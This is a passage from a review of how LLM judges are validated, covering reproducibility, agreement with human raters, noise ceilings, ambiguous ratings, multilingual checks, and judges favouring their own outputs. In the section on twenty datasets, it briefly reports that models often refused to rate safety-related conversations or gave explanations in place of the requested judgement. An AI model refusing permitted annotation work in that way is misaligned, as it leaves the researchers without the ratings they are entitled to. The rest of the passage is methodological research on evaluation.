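Storing the model doesn't guarantee identical replies. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical decisions, ran four models locally at temperature zero. Three became perfectly stable, but the fourth still varied slightly, about as much as a hosted model did. The study also cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which different hardware and batch settings changed a model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A team should publish its model, prompt, software versions and hardware details, and save every reply so that others can at least check the analysis.

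Storing an open-weight model doesn't reveal how it came to judge as it does. Dong and colleagues point out that developers of such models often keep the training data secret, so researchers can't rule out that it included the test texts. A stored judge also becomes outdated. A model that could assess the summaries of 2024 may miss the subtler errors of better systems, so a field that uses the same judge to keep results comparable may end up with a poor one.

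Quality is no longer a strong reason to prefer closed judges. Across the 20 datasets in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.50 with human scores, against 0.44 for Mixtral-8x22B, the best open-weight model. On the SummEval data, Mixtral had the higher correlation, 0.54 against 0.35. Those models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested closed models such as GPT-5.5 alongside open-weight ones such as gpt-oss 120b, and no model was consistently the best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3, from a family of open-weight models, agreed best with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth out of ten in two others. However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and smaller ones may be much worse.

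### A judge that is consistently wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small judges that many researchers could run on their own computers, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A small version of GPT-2 wrote 300 answers to 100 questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times:

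| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that got the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount by which the judge scored higher | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate, and on mathematics its correlation with the human scores was just 0.03. The study, published in September 2026, is limited because both judges date from 2024 and all the answers came from one very weak model. Tiwari also doesn't say who the human raters were, and their average pairwise correlation of 0.97 is extraordinarily high for this kind of task. Still, the result is enough to show that a judge's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy.

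An invented example shows how a perfectly consistent judge can get a ranking wrong. Suppose that a judge recognises the true quality of every answer but adds half a point if the answer is long. Three systems differ in how often they write long answers:

| | True quality | Share of long answers | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.9 | 10% | 3.95 |
| System B | 3.8 | 50% | 4.05 |
| System C | 3.6 | 100% | 4.10 |

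The judge ranks the systems in exactly the reverse of the right order every time, with a CV* of zero, and averaging 20 replies changes nothing. Suppose another judge randomly adds half a point to the correct score or subtracts half a point from it. Over 100 answers, its average for a system would typically be off by only 0.05, and it would get the whole order right about nine times in ten. Anyone who chose the judge with the more consistent scores across reruns would pick the wrong one.

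Something similar may have happened in one of Ayyagari's comparisons. Three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari looked only at questions on which a model's answer was about as long as the baseline's, two of the three judges preferred Claude. The judges may have been biased toward longer answers, but a longer answer can also be better because it contains more. Rerunning the evaluation or adding a second LLM judge would not have revealed this possible bias.

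Human panels can also share a bias, and hiring more raters from the same group won't remove it. But when a paper reports stable results from an LLM judge, readers should ask whether the researchers changed the judge or only ran it again.

### What researchers can publish

An evaluation is transparent if outsiders can see how it produced its scores. In principle, an LLM judge allows more of this than a human panel:

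| | Human raters | Closed judge | Open-weight judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every single rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity of the rater | Background and recruitment, but rarely names | Name of the version | The model itself |
| Notes made while rating | Only if raters write them | The reply, but sometimes not the reasoning before it | The whole output |
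| What shaped the rater's judgement | Partly, through questions about background and training | Very little | Very little if the training data is secret |
| A chance to question the same rater later | Seldom | Until the provider retires the version | Yes |

Some researchers publish detailed records of their LLM evaluations. Yorke published the code and the raw output of every run, and Sunkavalli published 110,571 requests with the models' replies. Good human studies also disclose many details. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report the instructions for their human raters, the number of ratings per sentence, the average pay of £9.95 an hour and the ethics approval.

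Ordinary practice is weaker for both methods. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of work that evaluated closed models, found that about 91% of it reported the prompts and about 53% provided a working link to data or code. That is a higher rate for prompts than *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found for instructions to human raters, although the two reviews cover different kinds of papers. But researchers seldom give the exact model version, which Dong and colleagues found in only 14% of mentions of closed models. Even *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of judges, used a name that meant "latest version" for one of its models and didn't record which version replied in its main runs.

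In some fields, missing details also hinder reproduction more than model retirement does. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) tried to reproduce studies in software engineering and found that most of the obstacles were unrelated to LLMs. They were incomplete files, poor documentation and faulty code, similar to the problems ReproHum found in human evaluations.

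### Whether explanations explain the score

An LLM judge can write a paragraph explaining each of thousands of scores, which would be too expensive to get from a human panel. However, these explanations may not give the real reasons for the scores.

A model's explanation can influence its score only if the model writes the explanation first. An explanation written after the score may be no more than a plausible defence of it. Yorke's experiment suggests that reasoning first does affect the result, since many more outcomes changed when GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict than when it ran again with the same instructions. The verdict-only prompt also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

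But reasoning that influences a score may still leave out the factor that mattered most. The judge in the invented example could call every long answer "thorough and well supported" and never mention length. Its explanations would be specific and sound sincere, but they wouldn't help anyone find the bias. The same model can also pick answer A in one run and answer B in the next, giving fluent reasons both times, even though at most one set of reasons can support the right verdict.

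Scores for separate qualities can mislead in the same way. Sunkavalli's judges scored each essay on five skills, and the five scores were more strongly correlated than differences between the essays seemed to explain. When six of the models scored each skill in a separate request, this excess correlation fell by about half. Part of a grammar score, for example, had therefore come from an impression of the whole essay. People do this too, and in a matched comparison on English essays, no judge did it more than the worse of two trained human raters.

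Researchers can test an LLM judge's explanation for a score by changing the text and scoring it again. If the explanation cites a wrong date in a summary, they can correct the date and see whether the score rises. If they suspect that the judge gives longer answers higher scores, they can pad answers with sentences that add no information and see whether the scores rise. Human raters would remember the first version or get tired, but an LLM judge can score hundreds of such pairs in an afternoon. These experiments reveal more about why a judge gives its scores than its written explanations do.

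## What agreement with human raters shows

An LLM judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so the usual way to defend one is to compare its scores with human ratings. Only a minority of the papers that Yang and colleagues examined report such a comparison, and those that do mostly give a correlation.

A correlation shows that the judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores, but not that the judge and people use the scale in the same way. A judge that scored every summary one point lower than people did would still have a correlation of 1. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case from SummEval. When scoring coherence, Mistral Large never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the experts' scores.

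Whether a judge looks usable or poor can also depend on the statistic. For relevance, the scores of an older judge called G-Eval had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts', but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25, because alpha also falls when the judge's scores are higher or lower overall than the experts'.

### Results on twenty datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* makes one of the broadest comparisons between LLM judges and people. Its benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, contains more than 70,000 items that people had already rated, drawn from 20 datasets. Eleven models rated the same items, using the original instructions where these were available. The results appeared in 2025, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

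The table shows rank correlations for GPT-4o, which did best on average. The last column shows how well one human rater's scores correlated with the panel's combined scores.

| What people rated | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English-to-German translations (2020) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chinese-to-English translations (2020) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
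| Replies in conversations (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Replies in conversations (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Testing GPT-4o only on recipes would have given a badly wrong estimate of its agreement with human raters on conversations. Individual raters agreed with their panels about as well on conversations as on recipes, so task difficulty doesn't explain the difference in GPT-4o's agreement.

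Results also varied by the quality rated. All the models' ratings correlated poorly with people's ratings of how engaging a text was. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on grammatical acceptability and verbosity, while two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. The team therefore questioned the common practice of using one model to judge every quality.

Agreement was worst on safety. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with people was −0.24, compared with 0.27 for a single human rater. Models often refused such tasks or gave an explanation instead of a judgement, and the researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones. These replacements can't explain the negative figure, because random answers pull agreement towards zero.

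All the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts, at least on graded scales. The team suggests that non-experts may rely on surface features, which LLMs also detect easily, but calls this explanation speculative. The models also agreed better with people about human-written texts than about machine-generated ones, although LLM judges are mostly used to rate machine output. Neither comparison holds the texts constant, however. Experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the gap between them may come from the texts they rated.

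Studies of newer judges are narrower. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models, which came very close to people's average ratings of toxicity and sentiment. That is encouraging after the JUDGE-BENCH results on toxicity, though averages can match even when ratings of individual sentences don't.

### One judge and two panels

To find out how much depends on the raters, one has to keep the texts and the judge the same and change only the people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, did this with SummEval, whose 1,600 summaries have ratings from both three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, an open-weight model from 2024. These are the correlations:

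| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A paper could make the judge look fairly good by reporting only the first column, or useless by reporting only the second. The second column doesn't reveal a flaw in the judge, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better. A stronger judge wouldn't help either. Between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and one 64 times as large, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

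The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random. Narayanan found that 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores lay between the 16 systems, so the experts considered some systems better than others. For the crowdworkers the figure was about 1%, which is what chance would produce. But 11% to 16% of the variance in their scores lay between articles, compared with 6% expected by chance. They apparently rated something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, such as how interesting the story was.

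Narayanan doesn't identify why the crowdworkers' ratings differed from the experts'. Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round. Summary length doesn't explain the crowdworkers' ratings. A general impression that influenced their scores for every quality doesn't explain them either, because their overall scores also didn't match the experts'.

Another possibility, which Narayanan doesn't discuss, is a clerical error. Somebody may have attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the same article. If so, the five scores for each summary would still agree and articles would still differ, but the differences between systems and nearly all correlation with the experts would disappear. The data look much like this. Narayanan checked that agreement within each panel matched published figures, but this kind of mix-up wouldn't affect that agreement.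 A quick test would be to check whether a few visibly broken summaries have low fluency scores from the crowdworkers.

Either explanation is a problem for the usual way of validating judges, because the crowdworkers' ratings would pass the standard check for reliable labels. The problem may not be unique to SummEval. Narayanan cites a 2021 machine translation study by Freitag and colleagues, in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did. Few datasets allow this comparison, since most merge their raters' scores into one. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval had two panels whose ratings of individual texts could be compared this way.

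Narayanan's result is the opposite of JUDGE-BENCH's, where models agreed better with non-experts. Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because the texts are the same, but it covers only one dataset and one family of models. The two results suggest that expertise has no fixed effect, and that a correlation means little unless the paper reports who the raters were.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with human ratings, because raters make errors that no judge can predict. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) defines this ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings. In the simplest model, each rating is the text's true quality plus a random error. The ratings' reliability is then the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and the ceiling is the square root of that share.

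For the relevance scores of SummEval's experts, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Two experts' scores for the same summaries correlate at 0.453. This is the reliability of a single expert.
2. Averaging k raters raises the reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For three experts, this is 1.359 / 1.906, or 0.713.
3. The ceiling is the square root of 0.713, which is 0.845.
4. Narayanan's judge reached 0.594. Dividing by 0.845 gives 0.70, an estimate of how well the judge would correlate with error-free ratings.

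The same correction gives 0.64 for coherence, 0.62 for consistency and 0.46 for fluency. The judge seemed slightly better at consistency than at relevance before the correction, but now seems better at relevance, where noisier expert ratings had limited the agreement a judge could reach.

When raters are noisy, even a perfect predictor can correlate only weakly with their ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used ratings of how safe streets look in images, and a single rating had a reliability of only about 0.14. A perfect predictor would correlate at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with the average of ten and 0.87 with the average of twenty. A correlation of 0.35 would therefore be close to the maximum for single ratings but well below it for averages of twenty.

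Agreement between two human raters is too easy a target, though people often use it instead. On relevance, Narayanan's judge exceeded the agreement of 0.453 between two experts but was still far below 0.845. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about software that marks essays, and finds that human agreement understates the ceiling by more when the markers are noisier. JUDGE-BENCH's figures for one human rater aren't a true ceiling either, which is why GPT-4o could exceed the figure for recipes.

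Noise in the judge's own scores lowers the measured correlation further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of image judgements, calculates the ceiling as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If an LLM judge had a reliability of 0.8 across reruns, the ceiling for relevance would fall from 0.845 to about 0.76. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found so much variation between runs that it was hard to measure how good the judgements were. Averaging several runs reduces this noise cheaply.

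The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. The SummEval experts' errors probably weren't, since they had seen one another's scores. Their true ceiling may therefore be lower, and the judge closer to it, than the figures suggest. The correction also doesn't show whether a panel measures the right thing. The reliability of the crowdworkers' average is about 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79 for coherence. Both panels would therefore look sound after correcting for noise, even though their scores have almost nothing in common.

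### Agreement about systems and about single texts

System-level correlations are usually higher than item-level ones because random errors cancel out in the averages. Suppose 16 systems each write 100 summaries. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between systems and 0.6 points among each system's summaries. The judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points to each summary's score. At the item level, its scores correlate with true quality at 0.49. Averaging over 100 summaries reduces the error to 0.12 points, so the system-level correlation is about 0.93.

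This judge would rank systems well but would be bad at picking out the faulty summaries. A high system-level correlation therefore doesn't justify using a judge's individual verdicts, for instance to filter training data.

A judge can pick the right overall winner even when its individual verdicts contain no useful information. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 52 comparisons between answers from Alpaca, an early chatbot, and GPT-3.5. People preferred GPT-3.5 in 79% of them and the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 90%. The judge matched the majority of the human raters in 73% of cases, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.01. Two raters who chose GPT-3.5 at these rates without reading anything would agree about 72% of the time.

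Claude and GPT-4 also judged another comparison, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude's overall preference rate was closer to the human rate (8 percentage points away, versus 21 for GPT-4), but GPT-4 agreed with people more often on single comparisons. With only 38 comparisons, this may be partly chance. Still, a paper can make either judge look better by choosing which measure to report.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for one system's style. In Narayanan's study, differences between systems accounted for 40% of the variance in the largest judge's scores and 27% in the experts'. The judge may be less noisy than the experts, or it may give some systems higher scores for their style. Length explains little of the difference, since removing its effect lowered the judge's figure only to 37%.

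### Texts on which people disagree

A judge can seem to match human raters because the data contain many texts on which people themselves disagree. Elangovan and colleagues showed this with a dataset called MNLI, in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They divided the items by how far the five agreed. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, again with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge:

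| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge seems to match human raters slightly better than a person does. But its advantage comes entirely from the items that people found unclear. These items favor the judge because when two people disagree about an item, a third answer can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. In a simulation, even random answers seemed to match people better than people matched one another when enough of the items were unclear.

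The comparison on the clear items is somewhat unfair to the judge. The 1.00 is true by definition, because Elangovan and colleagues selected these items for their unanimous answers, and a sixth person would probably fall short of it too. Still, the judge contradicted all five people on 11% of these items. Those are probably real errors, which the overall figure of 0.72 hides. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and unclear items.

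*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast. Five crowdworkers rated 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions on eight criteria, such as factual accuracy. The researchers then replaced one random crowdworker with an LLM. With the larger models, agreement among the five raters mostly stayed the same or rose, so the LLM seemed to rate much as another crowdworker would. But when the LLM replaced all five, the best model's correlation with their majority vote ranged from 0.54 to 0.93 across the criteria.

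Two crowdworkers and an LLM also matched the original majority less closely than three crowdworkers did (0.83 versus 0.89). An LLM therefore has to meet a lower standard to join a panel than to replace it. The alternative annotator test provides a statistical basis for replacing a person with an LLM, but its result also depends on how good the panel is.

### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

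Some disagreement comes from the question itself. For example, whether "What a genius" is a toxic reply to somebody's mistake depends on whether the writer was being friendly, and a careful rater may consider both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating forms still require a single answer, and people and models may pick differently even when they understand the text the same way.

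In a hypothetical example, people and two LLM judges rate 100 comments for toxicity. Seventy comments are clear and 30 are borderline. People who have to choose label the borderline ones "not toxic".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments it gets right | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Borderline comments it recognises as borderline | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Its answer to borderline comments when it has to choose | Toxic | Not toxic |
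| Agreement with people when everyone has to choose | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement when everyone may tick both answers | 100% | 60% |

The usual method would select judge B, although judge A understands every comment as people do.

Something like this happened in a real toxicity task with eight models. Under the usual method, in which raters had to choose one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small was second worst. When Guerdan and colleagues counted every answer that people considered reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected by the usual method did up to 31% worse than those selected by the new one.

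More raters wouldn't solve this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, single answers don't contain enough information to recover which answers people considered reasonable, unless the form covers every case. A form could do so by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" are defensible. Another remedy is to let raters tick every answer that could apply. Whoever uses the judge can then decide what to do with borderline cases. A children's forum might remove them all, while a newspaper's comment section might leave them up.

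### Agreement in other languages

An LLM judge that agrees with human raters in English may not agree with them in Nepali. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reviewed 33 NLP papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for languages with few digital resources. It found that 23 of them reported a comparison with human or reference labels, but it counted a paper even if it made the comparison in only one of its languages. One team built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and compared it with people only in English, for which human ratings already existed.

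Eight papers reported no check of their LLM judges, and three of these used the judges on texts in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as its only judge of Nepali text, citing earlier work on the languages GPT-4o covers. Another assumed the judge's preferences were correct in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá. The third used three LLM judges to score answers in Yorùbá without comparing them with human raters.

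The papers that did test judges in these languages give good reasons for caution. In one, agreement between people and LLMs on direct ratings fell for Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Fu and Liu measured consistency across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of about 0.3. Larger models and multilingual training didn't directly improve consistency.

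These results come from models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, but researchers can't assume that they do in untested languages. None of the 33 papers covered an indigenous American or Pacific language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. Qualified raters are also hardest to find in the languages where judges most need checking.

### Expert judgement of research ideas

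Agreement is hardest to interpret when experts have to judge something open-ended, such as whether a research idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

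Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The team also required the two scores to differ by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

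The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. The others, including some of the strongest available on other tasks, were not clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between the models and the human estimate is more convincing.

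Part of the gap arises because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both people and models not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. This implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

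The 77% is also less reliable than a direct measurement. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each from different researchers and compared them. They think this slightly underestimates agreement. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

Even a perfect score on TASTE would only show that a model predicts these ten researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worthwhile. According to the transcripts, 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers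 had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model apparently couldn't search the web, so neither could form a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, though reviewers of many real proposals are also short of time.

*IDEAlign* (2026) tested an LLM judge on a more modest task, rating how similar ideas were in two sets of educational data, including interpretations of pupils' mathematical reasoning. The judge matched experts' ratings 11% to 18% better than other automatic methods, but not well enough to replace the experts. *IDEAlign* recommends using the judge to decide what people should review.

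### When the human ratings are unreliable

People who want to replace human raters often argue that human ratings are unreliable and then cite agreement with those ratings as evidence for an LLM judge, but they can't rely fully on both claims. If the ratings are too poor to show which of two systems is better, they are also too poor to show that a judge ranks the systems correctly. Critics of LLM judges have the same problem, because a low correlation with a poor panel is weak evidence against a judge. Narayanan's judge disagreed with the crowdworkers, but the experts disagreed with them just as much, so that disagreement isn't a good reason to reject the judge.

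This dilemma is least serious when the errors in the ratings are random. Researchers can still validate a judge with ratings too noisy to settle the quality of any single text, because the errors cancel out over many raters and texts. Researchers who can't afford more raters can divide the measured correlation by the noise ceiling, but this also magnifies uncertainty. If the ceiling is 0.37, an error of 0.05 in the measured correlation becomes an error of about 0.14 in the corrected one.

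When raters have real differences of opinion, averaging their ratings would hide the differences researchers want to study, so Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing distributions instead. For example, researchers can take all the texts whose median human rating is 3 and check whether the judge's ratings of those texts are distributed in the same way as the human ratings. This method can miss large errors on a few texts, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend using it alongside the usual measures. They also point out that when people can't agree which of two systems is better, the systems may be about equally good.

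The problem is most serious when the raters are measuring the wrong thing, because more raters of the same kind will repeat the mistake. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* warns that people and LLMs may also agree because they share a bias. If both are impressed by confident writing, a high correlation will make two faulty methods seem to confirm each other.

Researchers can test human raters and an LLM judge without using either as the standard for the other, if they use texts whose quality is known independently. For example, they can take accurate summaries, change a date or a name in half of them, and give them all to both the raters and the judge. Any rater or judge that doesn't give the altered summaries lower scores for consistency isn't measuring consistency.

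JUDGE-BENCH includes a test of this kind, in which only one of two answers follows an instruction. GPT-4o's agreement with the correct choice, adjusted for chance, was 0.84 on ordinary pairs and 0.58 on pairs designed to make the wrong answer look attractive. For Mixtral-8x22B, it fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Testing only ordinary pairs would have made the gap between the two judges look much smaller.

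Such tests work for factual accuracy and for following instructions, but not for enjoyment, because nobody can add a known amount of enjoyment to a story. Human ratings remain the only standard for qualities that consist of people's reactions. If a team's three raters are unreliable, it can't solve this problem by using an LLM judge. It needs more raters, and they should resemble the people who will read the texts.

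## Judges related to the systems they score

Researchers test an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of particular systems, but they then use it to score newer systems, which may be related to it. A new system may run on the same model as the judge or one from the same family, may have been trained on the judge's judgments, or may use a similar judge to select its output. The system and the judge can then share a mistake that raises the system's score.

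### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own texts, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Researchers can't measure it just by counting how often a judge picks its own answer, because that answer may be the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the models' names. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers best overall.

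The study's main measure therefore keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. It takes an answer's average rank from the seven other judges and subtracts its rank from the model that wrote it. In this table, 1 is the best rank, and the first two columns follow from the published win rates and average ranks:

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
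| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was about the same (1.26) when the judges had no scoring criteria. Including these self-rankings can also change the order of a leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks just above Claude Sonnet 5 in the average over all eight judges, but below it when each model's ranking of its own answers is left out.

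Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that ordinary error can look like self-preference. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one simply because it can't solve the problem. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge chose that one just as often. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers about a 38% chance. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

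Some of the effects in that average were large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points. More of the effect remained on open-ended tasks, which are closer to what LLM judges do in NLP, but other LLMs supplied the "correct" verdicts for those tasks. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

Error may explain part of Ansari and colleagues' result too. A judge that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5, so an error-prone judge would move weak answers up towards the middle. That could explain the results for the two Qwen models, but not for Claude Opus 5, whose answers an error-prone judge would move down. Error also couldn't move GPT-5.6 Sol from an average rank of 4.7 to 1.7.

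The judges may have been right to prefer their own answers. A model that recommends a certain drug as the first choice will also rank highly any answer that recommends it, and if that drug is the best choice, the model's ranking is better than those of models that favor another. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, so their figures measure how far the judges disagreed, but not which of them was closer to expert opinion.

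### Relatives and familiar text

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for the same effect within model families and included a human check. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. Counting ties as half, Yi's answers won 50% of their comparisons with a Yi judge and 42% with judges from the other families. Qwen's answers won 62% with a Qwen judge and 54% with the others. Across the four families, win rates were between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family.

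Two NLP researchers had agreed on a verdict for 266 of the pairs. The family effect was no smaller when Awuni and colleagues took these verdicts into account, so it probably doesn't come from differences in quality that people can see. The judges were models from 2024, and they were poor judges in other ways too, since 55% of their verdicts changed when the answers swapped places.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from related models was easier for the judges to predict: they gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because some unmeasured feature may make a text both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

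In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten recent models choose story elements, such as events and settings, from a ready-made list of 200. Each model chose 20 elements and did this 30 times. The models then scored their own and one another's choices without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the others' on a scale from 1 to 7, but nearly all the judges liked Kimi's choices. After adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

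The effect disappeared when the judges had none of their own wording to recognise, which fits the idea that they respond to familiar wording. But the judges still varied widely around that average, and choosing story elements is quite different from writing a summary.

Judges scored the same choice about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. But when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Perhaps the judges didn't identify which name was theirs. Hiding names is sensible but won't remove a preference that comes from the text.

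### Can an LLM replace the assessors at TREC?

The most extensive dispute about judges related to the systems they score comes from information retrieval, the study of search. A retrieval system takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents or passages. Human assessors evaluate the system by rating how well each result answers the query. TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, has worked this way since the 1990s.

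*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) compared NIST's assessors with UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The researchers used 77 runs submitted by 19 teams in 2024, each containing one system's ranked lists for 301 queries. The assessors graded the passages for 27 queries without help from the LLM. The researchers scored every run twice, once with each set of grades, using nDCG, a measure that is higher when the most relevant passages come first.

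The two rankings of the runs had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means they ordered only 5% or 6% of pairs differently. For single queries, tau averaged 0.55. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual assessment for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC. On other queries, they had assessors correct the LLM's grades and saw no obvious benefit to justify the cost.

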